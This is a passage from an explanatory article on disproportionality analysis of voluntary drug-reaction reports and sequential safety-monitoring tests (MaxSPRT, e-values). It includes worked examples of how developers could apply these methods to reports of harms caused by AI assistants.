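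Developers can also limit how much training changes the system. Chittepu and colleagues penalise the trained model for moving far from the original, a common practice that helps preserve the quality of its answers. Such a penalty would slow a shift to B if the original mostly used A, but it would slow a shift to A just as much if the original mostly used B.

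## Finding signals in voluntary reports

Drug regulators mostly work from voluntary reports, each naming a suspected drug and the harm that followed, because they rarely have complete usage logs or random audits. They usually don't know how many people took a drug, so they compare drugs with one another instead of calculating rates. If liver failure makes up a much larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all others, the drug may be causing it.

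Pharmacologists call such an excess disproportionality. Regulators search for it by computer because there are too many reports to read. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, received more than 2.7 million reports in 2019 (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021, *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*).

### The two-by-two table

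Suppose a database holds 50,500 reports, of which 500 are about drug X.

| | Liver failure | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 49,800 | 50,000 |
| Total | 220 | 50,280 | 50,500 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the harm's share of the reports about drug X by its share of the reports about other drugs:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 4% / 0.4% = 10.

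The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad/bc ≈ 10.4.

The other two common measures start from an expected count, E, which is the number of reports the pair would have if the drug and the harm were unrelated. Drug X accounts for 500 of the 50,500 reports, so it should account for the same fraction of the 220 reports of liver failure:

E = (a + b)(a + c) / (a + b + c + d) ≈ 2.2.

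Spontaneous reporting databases include only people who took a drug, so reports about other drugs have to serve as the control group (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026, *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*).

The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the observed count to the expected count. Here it is log₂(20/2.2) ≈ 3.2. An IC of 0 means the pair has as many reports as expected, and each additional point means twice as many.

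The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) also starts from observed and expected counts, but it adjusts each pair's ratio according to how ratios vary across the whole database. The method assumes that each pair has a true ratio λ and fits a probability distribution to the λ values of all pairs. Combining this distribution with a pair's own counts gives a posterior distribution for that pair's λ, and the EBGM is the geometric mean of that posterior.

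Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, list the usual thresholds.

| Measure | Value for drug X | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 10 (95% interval 6.4 to 15.7) | Lower end above 1 and at least 3 reports; or PRR of at least 2, chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 reports |
| ROR | 10.4 (95% interval 6.5 to 16.6) | Lower end above 1 and at least 3 reports |
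| IC | 3.2 | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 |
| EBGM | Depends on the rest of the database | Lower end of the 90% interval at least 2 |

Chi-square measures how far the table departs from one with no link between drug and harm, and is about 140 here. The interval for the PRR is

ln PRR ± 1.96 √(1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d))

on the logarithmic scale. The term 1/a is by far the largest, so the precision depends almost entirely on the 20 reports that name both the drug and the harm. Another million reports about other drugs would hardly narrow the interval.

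### Shrinking a ratio that rests on one report

Most pairs have far fewer reports than this. Suppose the same database has 50 reports about a rarely used drug and 10 reports of a rare harm. The expected count for the pair is 50 × 10 / 50,500, or about 0.01. A single report naming both would give an observed-to-expected ratio of about 100, ten times the ratio for drug X.

Chance produces many such ratios. A database with 1,000 drugs and 1,000 harms has a million drug-harm pairs. If each pair had an expected count of 0.01, about 10,000 pairs would have at least one report by coincidence, giving each a ratio of at least 100.

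Shrinkage pulls a ratio towards 1, and pulls harder when there are fewer data. Noguchi, Tachi and Teramachi (2019), in *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems*, describe a simple version that adds 0.5 to both counts:

log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)].

For the single report, the ratio inside the logarithm falls from 100 to 1.5/0.51, or about 2.9. With 100 reports and an expected count of 1, the ratio also starts at 100 but falls only to 67. For drug X the ratio falls from 9.2 to 7.7, which lowers the IC from 3.2 to 2.9.

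The gamma-Poisson model behind the EBGM has the same effect. It assumes that the number of reports N follows a Poisson distribution with mean λE, and that λ follows a gamma distribution with parameters γ and δ before anyone looks at the pair. After N reports, the average plausible value of λ is

(N + γ) / (E + δ).

The two parameters have the same effect as adding γ reports to the observed count and δ to the expected count. With both set to 0.5, the formula gives the same 2.9 for the single report. The lower end of the 90% interval is about 0.3, far below the threshold of 2. Drug X would have an EBGM of about 7.5 and a lower end of about 5.1, so it would still be flagged. In practice, analysts estimate the parameters from the database, and the usual version uses a mixture of two gamma distributions.

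Shrinkage delays real discoveries only slightly. For the pair with an expected count of 0.01, the lower end of the 95% interval for the IC would rise above 0 at the third report.

The PRR and the ROR have no shrinkage and treat each pair separately. Tan and colleagues warn that this can produce too many false discoveries when analysts screen thousands of pairs. They describe a likelihood ratio test that simulates many tables in which drug and harm are unrelated and records the most extreme result for the drug in each. The test flags a pair in the real data only if its result exceeds nearly all of those extremes. Screening the same pair again every month adds to the risk of false alarms, so it requires a sequential test.

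### How many reactions go unreported

Researchers measure under-reporting by searching intensively for adverse drug reactions and then checking how many had been reported. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed such studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

Doctors don't reliably report even the worst reactions. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, large areas of skin detach and many patients die. Aung, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, cite a Canadian study that counted 674 cases over six years, only 4% of which reached the national reporting programme. They also cite three Australian studies of severe skin and allergic reactions in which reporting rates ranged from 44% to 72%, although at least one of these studies counted reports to the hospitals' own systems.

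Recent evidence from Switzerland is closer to the Canadian figure. Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, used diagnosis codes to search the records of four hospitals. They reviewed 814 admissions, stopping once they had confirmed 200 caused by a drug, and estimated that the hospitals had roughly 500 such admissions a year. The hospitals had been sending about 18 reports a year, or fewer than 4 for every 100 of these admissions, even though Swiss law requires doctors to report them. The share reported was probably even lower, because the 18 included reactions that did not lead to admission. Checking a record took a median of one minute, and compiling and sending a report took eight.

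A French study, *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, estimated that the national reporting database contained 6.1% of acute kidney injuries caused by drugs, while a specially assembled group of hospital patients contained 75%. Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. For example, a hospital list might have 75 cases and a reporting database 8, with 6 cases on both. The hospital list then contains three quarters of the reported cases. If it also contains three quarters of all cases, the total is 100 and the reporting rate is 8%.

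Capture-recapture estimates the total number of cases from two lists. It can do this, although two error-prone detectors could not, because it assumes that every listed case is real and that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. If severe cases are more likely to appear on both lists, the estimated total will be too low and the reporting rate will seem higher than it is.

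Some of the older estimates may be out of date. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues, 2026) found that reports per 10,000 patients with prescriptions rose from 4.1 in 2012 to 10.1 in 2021. Most of the increase came between 2017 and 2018, when companies had to start forwarding non-serious reports to the European database, and most of it consisted of consumers' reports of non-serious reactions. The rate of serious reports stayed at about 3 per 10,000 until 2020 and then fell slightly, so there is little sign that under-reporting of serious reactions decreased.

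The reasons for not reporting suggest that some harms go unreported more often than others. In a study of physicians cited by Aung and colleagues, about three quarters cited the reaction being already well known as a reason for not reporting, and two thirds cited uncertainty about the cause. Patients have different reasons. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies, and in 10 of them patients did not recognise a reaction or did not know that they could or should report it.

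### Which reporting errors cancel

A ratio can be right even if most reports are missing. Suppose the chance that someone reports a case is the product of one factor for the drug and another for the harm. Let A, B, C and D be the true numbers of cases, x and y the factors for drug X and the other drugs, and h and k the factors for liver failure and other harms. Then

a = Axh, b = Bxk, c = Cyh, d = Dyk,

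and so

ROR = ad/bc = AD/BC.

All four reporting factors cancel. The number of people who take drug X also cancels, because doubling it doubles both A and B. Regulators can therefore search the database without knowing how many people take each drug.

The factors do not cancel if people report a particular harm more often for a particular drug. The table shows how several changes would affect drug X.

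| What changes | a | b | c | d | PRR | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 480 | 200 | 49,800 | 10 | 10.4 |
| All reporting falls by half | 10 | 240 | 100 | 24,900 | 10 | 10.4 |
| Reports of every harm double for X | 40 | 960 | 200 | 49,800 | 10 | 10.4 |
| Reports of liver failure double for all drugs | 40 | 480 | 400 | 49,800 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Reports of liver failure double for X only | 40 | 480 | 200 | 49,800 | 19.2 | 20.8 |
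| Reports of other harms halve for X only | 20 | 240 | 200 | 49,800 | 19.2 | 20.8 |
| Another drug adds 2,000 reports of liver failure | 20 | 480 | 2,200 | 49,800 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Uniform under-reporting still makes signals harder to find. If people reported only a tenth as much, the PRR for drug X would still be 10, but a would be 2, below the usual minimum of three reports.

#### Publicity and spill-over

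A newspaper story about liver failure in patients taking drug X could double the count a while leaving b, c and d almost unchanged, which would raise the PRR from 10 to about 19. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of DPP-4 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs for which reports of heart failure increased although nobody had established a link. They suggest recalculating the ratio over time to see whether it jumps after the publicity. They also note that recent studies have found this bias less important than earlier studies did.

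Publicity about one drug can also increase reports for similar drugs. After the withdrawal of cerivastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, reports of muscle breakdown also increased for other statins. These extra reports raise a in each similar drug's own table, but they raise c in the table for the drug that attracted the publicity, which lowers its PRR. If related drugs received 100 extra reports of liver failure, the PRR for drug X would fall from 10 to 6.7.

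A drug can also seem to cause a side effect that comes from another drug patients take with it. Patients with diabetes often take ACE inhibitors for blood pressure, so these drugs may appear in many reports of low blood sugar that the diabetes medicine caused.

#### Time since launch

Reporting often peaks in the first year or two after a drug's launch, a pattern known as the Weber effect. If reports of every harm rise by the same proportion, the ratio does not change, but the mix of harms may also shift. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* (Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues, 2015) studied five drugs from one company. For the first six months after launch, the company's representatives regularly visited hospitals and clinics to ask about reactions. Reports peaked within that period for three of the drugs. For all five, serious reactions made up a larger share of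 reports afterwards.

If doctors lose interest in minor reactions but keep reporting serious ones, b falls while a stays the same. Halving b raises the PRR for drug X to 19, as doubling a does, although the drug has not become more dangerous. Matsuda and colleagues could not rule out a real change in the reactions because they did not know how many patients took each drug.

#### Masking and duplicates

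A drug notorious for causing a harm can mask the signal for that harm in other drugs. In the last row of the table, another drug adds 2,000 reports of liver failure to c. Liver failure then makes up 4.2% of the reports about drugs other than X, slightly more than its share for drug X, and the signal disappears. An analyst can restore the signal by removing the notorious drug's reports and recalculating, but has to suspect masking first.

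Duplicates are most harmful when counts are small. Suppose a drug has 50 reports, including one of liver failure, and its PRR is 5. If two more copies of that report enter the database, the PRR rises to 14 and the count reaches three, so a single patient's case is enough to raise a flag. Shrinkage doesn't solve this because it treats the copies as independent reports. Duplicates among the reports about other drugs raise c, which can mask a signal. Cutroneo and colleagues warn that some duplicates are likely to remain even after cleaning.

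### How well the methods find known reactions

The main test of these methods is whether they would have found reactions that experts later accepted. The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) applied the PRR to reports from September 2003 to March 2007. During that time, regulators added 405 medically important reactions to the official information for 191 products.

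| When the PRR flagged the reaction | Reactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the usual methods | 217 | 53.6% |
| After the usual methods | 79 | 19.6% |
| Not during the study | 109 | 26.9% |

For the 217 reactions the PRR found earlier, its average lead was 2.45 years. This is only a potential gain, because someone would still have had to investigate each flag and reach the right conclusion. The screening produced 1,561 flags that needed evaluation, or 7.2 for each reaction found early. The EMA researchers concluded that regulators should use the method alongside existing ones.

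Khouri and colleagues used a reference set of 165 drug-harm pairs that experts consider real and 234 that they consider false. Using the ROR on the standard set of VigiBase reports, they missed 35.7% of the real pairs and flagged 7.3% of the false ones. The IC gave nearly identical results.

About six in seven of those flags were correct, but real reactions made up 41% of the reference set and would be much rarer in routine screening. If only 1% of drug-harm pairs were real reactions, about one flag in twelve would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. The four harms in the test, which include heart attack and kidney injury, also have many causes other than drugs. Cutroneo and colleagues consider voluntary reports better suited to rare harms that drugs typically cause.

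The choice of reports made more difference than the choice of measure. The table shows how the ROR performed with different selections.

| Reports used | Real reactions missed | False pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All reports in which the drug was a suspect | 35.7% | 7.3% |
| Also reports in which the patient merely took the drug | 24.2% | 37.6% |
| Comparison only with drugs for similar conditions | 52.1% | 16.6% |
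| Only the first five years after approval | 60.0% | 3.4% |

Comparing similar drugs did worse on both measures. One likely reason is that similar drugs often cause the same harm, so the comparison group also contains the reaction the analyst is looking for. In the first five years, more than half of the pairs had too few reports to calculate an ROR.

About 60% of pairs were flagged by some of seven such analyses but not by others. All seven flagged only 37 of the 165 real reactions. A researcher who tried several analyses could therefore often find one that supported the desired conclusion. Khouri and colleagues recommend publishing the whole set, because the number of analyses that flag a pair is informative. The median number was five for real reactions and zero for false ones.

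*Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* concludes from a European research programme that regulators can choose a measure for convenience, but should set the threshold by weighing early detection against the number of flags their staff can investigate. Flags also become less reliable the longer a drug has been on the market. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* attributes this partly to wider use in more varied patients and to the accumulation of unrelated reports.

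### Why a high ratio is not a high risk

A PRR of 10 does not mean that drug X makes liver failure ten times as likely. Suppose people report 6% of cases, so the 20 reports represent about 333 patients. If 10,000 people took the drug, about 1 in 30 had liver failure. If 10 million took it, about 1 in 30,000 did. The two-by-two table could be the same in both cases.

The ratio also depends on the drug's other harms. Suppose drug Y has as many users and as many reports of liver failure (20) as X, but it also often causes rashes, so it has 2,000 reports in total. Liver failure makes up 1% of them, for a PRR of 2.5. Y is just as dangerous to the liver as X, but its ratio is a quarter as high. For the same reason, a ratio below 1 isn't evidence that a drug protects against a harm.

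Comparisons of RORs with better evidence have produced mixed results. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) describes a study that found only a weak correlation between RORs and the odds ratios in systematic reviews across 125 adverse effects of six drugs. Another study found a significant correlation, but it covered only 15 reactions, all of which regulators had already acted on. A high ROR may therefore track risk better among reactions already known to be important than among new flags, which are the ones regulators need to judge.

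### From a flag to a signal

People must read the reports before a statistical flag can become a signal. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* describes how the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which analyses the WHO database, does this. After computer screening, assessors check whether the product information already describes the reaction. They also discard groups of reports that have an obvious alternative explanation or contain too little information. Experts then examine the remaining cases in depth, review the literature and decide whether the evidence is strong enough to publish.

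For drug X, reviewers would want to know whether each patient's liver was healthy beforehand, how soon the failure began, what else the patient took and whether the patient recovered after stopping the drug. Many reports omit these details. Aung and colleagues cite a Brazilian study in which only 4.4% of 999 reports were complete enough for reviewers to assess the cause, although studies in several other countries found that nearly half or more were well documented. Even a careful review of cases has no comparison group, so establishing cause usually requires a different kind of study.

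Academic researchers often skip the review. Anyone can download the coded data from the US Food and Drug Administration's database, but Cutroneo and colleagues note that the written case descriptions are not public because they could identify patients. An online calculator can produce a ratio in seconds, and many published analyses claim more than the ratio supports. An assessment of 100 published studies, cited by both Loke and colleagues and Cutroneo and colleagues, found that 40% used causal language to interpret their results in the abstract or conclusion.

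Loke and colleagues looked for follow-up studies of 56 suspected new reactions to 24 drugs, which researchers had published between 2017 and 2021. By June 2023 they had found none that confirmed a reaction. A later study of one suspected reaction, miscarriage after antiviral treatment, had found no link between the drugs and poor birth outcomes. They found no detailed tests of the others, so most of these reactions remain unresolved rather than disproved.

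### What an AI version would need

The same calculations would work for AI systems if a shared database held reports about many of them. A developer that collects reports only about its own assistant can fill in a and b but not c and d, which count reports about other systems. Cutroneo and colleagues mention drug databases with as few as 500 reports, so covering enough different systems may be harder than collecting enough reports.

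One dominant product would distort the comparison. If an assistant accounts for 80% of all reports, it is also expected to account for 80% of the reports of each harm. Its observed-to-expected ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25, even if every report of a harm is about it. The EBGM could not reach its usual threshold of 2, so analysts would have to use the PRR or the ROR, which compare the assistant only with other systems.

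A harm that all systems cause equally would not show up in any of the measures. If every chatbot encouraged delusions at the same rate and users reported them equally often, each chatbot would have a PRR of about 1. Many chatbots have similar training and do similar work, whereas drugs in a general database differ greatly in their chemistry and uses. Including other kinds of software would broaden the comparison, but their users might report different kinds of problem.

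The reports would need shared harm codes. Suppose drug X were an assistant and the harm were dangerous medical advice. If its developer filed half of the assistant's 20 reports under "factual error" while other developers filed all of theirs under "medical harm", the assistant's PRR would fall from 10 to 5. If every developer split its reports the same way, the ratio would stay at 10, but each heading would have half as many reports.

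Each report would also have to identify the product version. Suppose an old version has 9,500 reports, of which 38 describe the harm, the same 0.4% as for other systems. A new version has 500 reports, of which 20 describe it. The new version's PRR is 10, but if the reports don't record the version, only the PRR for the whole product can be calculated, and it is 1.45. Splitting versions too finely can also hide the signal. If the 20 reports were spread evenly over ten minor updates, each update would have two, which is below the minimum of three. Developers would have to say which updates changed the system's behaviour enough to count as a new product.

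The design of the reporting form also matters. Adding a prominent report button to an assistant might double the reports of every harm, which would leave its ratios unchanged. But a button labelled "dangerous medical advice" might double the reports of that harm alone, making the assistant look twice as bad as a competitor that gave the same advice without such a button.

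## Testing repeatedly as data arrive

A developer who wants to catch a new harm early has to check the reports as they come in, perhaps every week. Every check is another chance for a coincidence to look like harm, so ordinary statistical tests become unreliable. Sequential tests account for the repeated checks.

### False alarms from weekly looks

An ordinary test raises an alarm when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real excess, so a single test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the effect of repeating the test on accumulating data and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05.

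| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm | Stricter p-value that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

With 50 looks, the chance of a false alarm is 32%, which is about the risk a developer would run by testing an unchanged system weekly for a year. The chance would be 92% if each look used only new data, but it is lower because successive looks share most of their data. It still reaches 100% if the looks continue indefinitely.

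Pocock's stricter p-value thresholds solve the problem if the researchers fix the number of looks in advance. More generally, they can plan how much of the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm to use at each look. Statisticians call this alpha spending, after α, the symbol for that chance.

### The sequential probability ratio test

In 1945 Abraham Wald developed a test that compares two explanations after every new observation. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* gives the version for counts of rare events. Let c be the number of events observed so far and μ the number expected if nothing is wrong. The alternative is that the risk is R times as high, so the expected number is Rμ. For a Poisson distribution, the probability of the observed count under the alternative, divided by its probability if nothing is wrong, is

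[e^(−Rμ) (Rμ)ᶜ / c!] / [e^(−μ) μᶜ / c!] = Rᶜ e^(−(R − 1)μ).

Its logarithm, the log-likelihood ratio, is

c ln R − (R − 1)μ.

Each observed event adds ln R to the log-likelihood ratio, and exposure without events lowers it. The test raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches an upper boundary A, and accepts the hypothesis of no increase when the ratio falls to a lower boundary B.

To find A, consider all the sequences of data that reach it. Each is at least A times as probable under the alternative as it is if nothing is wrong. If the test should detect a real increase with probability 1 − β, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most (1 − β)/A. Setting this equal to α gives

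A = (1 − β)/α,

and the same reasoning gives B = β/(1 − α). With α at 5% and β at 10%, the boundaries for the log-likelihood ratio are 2.89 and −2.25.

Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, applied Wald's test to deaths after 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts. They calculated each patient's risk of death from age, illnesses and other factors, so a hospital with sicker patients had a higher expected number of deaths. They set the test to detect a doubling of the odds of death. It flagged all five cases in which the state's annual analysis had found a hospital's death rate too high, and raised one false alarm. The state's first public finding came out at least two years after the data were collected, while the test could have warned the hospital within the year. But the five cases came from only two hospitals, and the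 test used records that the state had already checked.

#### Choosing the size of the increase

In the running example, users send 25 reports per million conversations. If a new version of the assistant is no worse, the developer should expect 2 reports in its first 80,000 conversations. Suppose users send 8. A test for a doubled rate gives 8 ln 2 − 2 = 3.55, which is above the upper boundary of 2.89, so it raises an alarm. A test for a 20% increase gives 8 ln 1.2 − 0.4 = 1.06, which is between the boundaries, so the developer would have to keep waiting.

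Vaccine researchers had a worse version of this problem. Davis (2013) reports in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that for one childhood vaccine, a test for a doubled risk raised an alarm, while a test for a 20% increase led to the conclusion that there was no increase. The reverse can also happen. With 240 events observed and 200 expected, the test for a 20% increase gives 3.8 and raises an alarm, but the test for a doubling gives −34 because the data fit no increase much better than a doubling.

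### The maximised test

The statistician Martin Kulldorff solved the problem by letting the data determine R. The log-likelihood ratio is highest where its derivative with respect to R, c/R − μ, is zero. This gives R = c/μ, the observed count divided by the expected count. Substituting it gives the statistic for the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT:

LLR = c ln(c/μ) − (c − μ).

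The statistic is set at zero if c is no greater than μ, because the test looks only for increases. For 8 reports with 2 expected, R is 4 and

LLR = 8 ln 4 − 6 = 5.09.

The data are therefore e^5.09, or about 162, times as probable if the rate is four times as high as if it is unchanged.

#### Setting the alarm threshold

Wald's boundary of 2.89 is too low for the maximised test, because choosing the best-fitting R makes the evidence look as strong as possible. The right threshold also depends on how long monitoring may last, so analysts fix a maximum length T, measured in expected events. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) explain how to find the threshold by simulation. They generate a million monitoring histories with no excess risk, record the highest LLR in each, and set the threshold so that no more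 than 5% of these maximums exceed it.

*Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives exact thresholds for testing after every event. The threshold is 3.47 for a T of 10, 3.63 for 20 and 4.32 for 1,000. The assistant's 5.09 exceeds all of them. If T is 20, which corresponds to 800,000 conversations, seven reports when two were expected would trigger an alarm, because the LLR would be 3.77. A single ordinary test at that point would have needed only six reports.

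The test can also raise an alarm after a single event if it comes early enough. With a T of 20, one report would trigger an alarm within the first 400 conversations, when fewer than about 0.01 reports are expected. Kulldorff and Silva therefore suggest requiring a minimum of three to six events. With a minimum of three, the threshold falls from 3.63 to 3.29. For a doubled risk, the chance of detection then rises from 92.1% to 93.6%, and the average alarm comes slightly sooner, when 6.6 events are expected instead of 7.0.

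Small increases are much harder to detect. With a T of 20 and no minimum, the test would detect a risk 1.5 times as high only 45% of the time. Extending T to 100 raises this to 98%, but the alarm would then come, on average, only when 30 events are expected, or after 1.2 million of the assistant's conversations.

#### Uncertain baselines and late changes

These thresholds assume that the expected rate is known exactly. A developer who estimated it from 25 reports about the previous version could easily be wrong by 20%. When the historical group is less than five times the size of the monitored group, *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) recommends a conditional version of the test that allows for this uncertainty. The assistant's developer would need that version, because it has a million earlier conversations and will monitor 800,000.

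The maximised test is also slow to detect a problem that starts late. Suppose the assistant has 100 reports when 100 were expected, and then a change in its search tool leads to 8 reports in a period when 2 were expected. The totals are 108 and 102, so the LLR is only 0.17, compared with 5.09 for the recent data alone. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends change-point detection for deployed language models, because their users, tools and source documents may change. This method searches for an unknown date after which the data behave differently.

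### Weekly monitoring in the Vaccine Safety Datalink

The Vaccine Safety Datalink connects vaccination records to later diagnoses for more than nine million members of US health plans. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set it up with four health plans in 1990. Because it covers everyone in the plans, researchers know how many people were vaccinated and do not have to rely on reports of reactions.

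The manufacturer's withdrawal of the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield in 1999 created the demand for faster monitoring. By then, more than 500,000 American infants had received the vaccine. Studies found that it raised the risk of a dangerous bowel obstruction more than twentyfold between 3 and 14 days after vaccination. In 2003 the researchers ran the test on old Datalink records as if they had arrived weekly, and it quickly detected this risk.

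The same trial gave the wrong answer for another vaccine. Earlier studies had shown that a new whooping cough vaccine caused fewer seizures than the old one, but the replay showed more. According to Davis, the health plans had probably become better at recording diagnoses over time, so the number of recorded seizures rose as doctors switched to the new vaccine. When the researchers adjusted for this trend, the new vaccine again appeared safer. A chatbot developer who launched a new version and a more visible report button together could similarly mistake an increase in reporting for an increase in violations.

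Weekly monitoring began in earnest in 2005. Each plan sends only five to ten variables, such as the number of people vaccinated that week and the number with each diagnosis, by age and sex. Davis warns that investigators always want more detail, and that adding it would make the weekly files too expensive to produce.

Monitoring soon proved useful for two vaccines. Doctors had reported several cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a new meningitis vaccine. The Datalink found no increase, and vaccination continued, although the numbers were too small to rule out a modest risk. For a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, it found twice the seizure risk of giving the chickenpox vaccine separately. Further analyses confirmed the result, and the official recommendation changed.

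Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 18 recent studies that used this kind of monitoring, all of them on vaccines. Ten ran the analysis weekly and five monthly. The shingles vaccine Shingrix at first appeared to raise the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome fivefold, but the increase did not persist as monitoring continued. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the method suits vaccines better than other medicines because a vaccination happens on a known day, many people receive it quickly, and the harms of interest appear soon afterwards. An AI system used every day is more like a long-term medication, so the method may suit it less well unless the harm comes from a single answer.

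### The Korean COVID-19 vaccine study

Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, tested how much time sequential monitoring could have saved. They used the records of more than 43 million vaccinated people and ran the maximised test on the data available at the end of each month from March 2021. They compared cases of heart attack, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) with rates from 2018 and 2019. They also tested colonic diverticulitis, an intestinal condition, as a negative control. An alarm required at least two cases and strong evidence that the rate exceeded the background rate by more than a set margin, which appears from their results to have been 50%.

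The test raised no alarm for heart attacks or the negative control. For myocarditis, the first alarm came on 30 September 2021, for people aged 18 to 39 who had received an mRNA vaccine. There had been 11 cases after the first dose, when about 1.6 were expected. The Korean authorities did not announce a causal link until 14 March 2022, more than five months later. For a protein-based vaccine, the alarm came six months before the authorities acted, but it was based on two cases after each dose.

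The test also raised alarms for anaphylaxis from April 2021, but the authorities had recognised that risk before vaccination began. Two of these alarms disappeared when Jeong and colleagues adjusted for the time of year.

The five-month lead for myocarditis may be too optimistic. Doctors in other countries had already reported the problem, so Korean doctors may have diagnosed it more readily, which would have increased the count and possibly triggered the alarm earlier.

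Jeong and colleagues corrected for repeated looks within each group but not for the number of groups. With nine combinations of vaccine and dose, four age groups and four outcomes, there were up to 144 tests. At a 5% false alarm rate for each test, we could expect about seven false alarms even if the vaccines were harmless. But up to 72 of the tests concerned heart attacks and the negative control, and none of these gave an alarm, so the actual false alarm rate was probably well below 5%, possibly because of the safety margin.

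### Data that change after a test has used them

Sequential tests normally assume that old data don't change as new data arrive, but a doctor may revise a diagnosis, or an audit may remove a case. Silva and Maro show how a small correction can invalidate an alarm. Suppose four patients have an adverse event, and each event has a one in three chance of falling within the period of interest if the vaccine is harmless. The chance that all four do is (1/3)⁴, or 1.2%, which is within the 2.5% chance of a false alarm that the researchers allowed for the first look. If one event later turns out to have happened outside the period, the chance of at least three of the four falling within it is 11.1%, which is above that limit.

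They then simulated counts that included events which later proved false, with a 5% limit on false alarms.

| False events counted | False alarms, ordinary test | False alarms, allowing for one false event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 17.0% | 12.8% |

Their solution, robust alpha spending, sets the thresholds high enough to tolerate a chosen number of false events. If the true risk is doubled, the average alarm comes about 15% later with an allowance of one false event and about 46% later with an allowance of three. Researchers have to choose the allowance in advance, preferably based on past corrections. If the allowance is too low, the false alarm rate still exceeds 5%.

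The method is designed to handle a few errors, but 20 of the assistant's 25 reports are mistaken, so careful review would remove most of the data. The assistant's developer would do better to compare unreviewed reports with each other, or reviewed reports with each other, than to rely on the method's allowance for errors.

### Betting against safety

The maximised test requires a planned end to monitoring, but a developer may not know how long a product will remain in use. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes tests that don't need a planned end. Such a test works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets repeatedly that the system is less safe than claimed, staking all the money each time. Each bet must be fair, meaning that if the claim is true, the bet returns on average no more than its stake. If the money grows a lot, the claim is probably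 false.

By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. For example, *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets is no more than 50%. Likewise, an alarm set at 20 dollars has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, no matter how often the developer looks or when monitoring stops.

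The payoff from one bet is an e-value, and the running total is an e-process. Wald's likelihood ratio is an e-process if R is fixed in advance. Its expected value when the claim is true is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of

(probability if the claim is true) × (probability under the alternative) / (probability if the claim is true).

The first and last terms cancel, and the remaining probabilities add up to 1, so the bet is fair.

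If 8 reports arrive when 2 were expected, a gambler who started with one dollar and bet on a doubled rate would have 2⁸e⁻², or about 35 dollars, which is enough for an alarm. The maximised test's ratio of 162 is not a valid e-value, because it amounts to choosing the bet after seeing the result. A gambler who does not know R can instead split the dollar equally between R = 1.5, 2 and 4. These bets would be worth about 9, 35 and 162 dollars per dollar staked, so the gambler would have the average, about 69 dollars.

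A small total does not show that a system is safe, because a gambler who never risks anything will always have one dollar, however dangerous the system is. A test that lets monitoring continue forever is also somewhat slower to raise an alarm. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a developer who commits to a final date can use a threshold below 1/α, but may then exceed the permitted false alarm rate by monitoring past that date.

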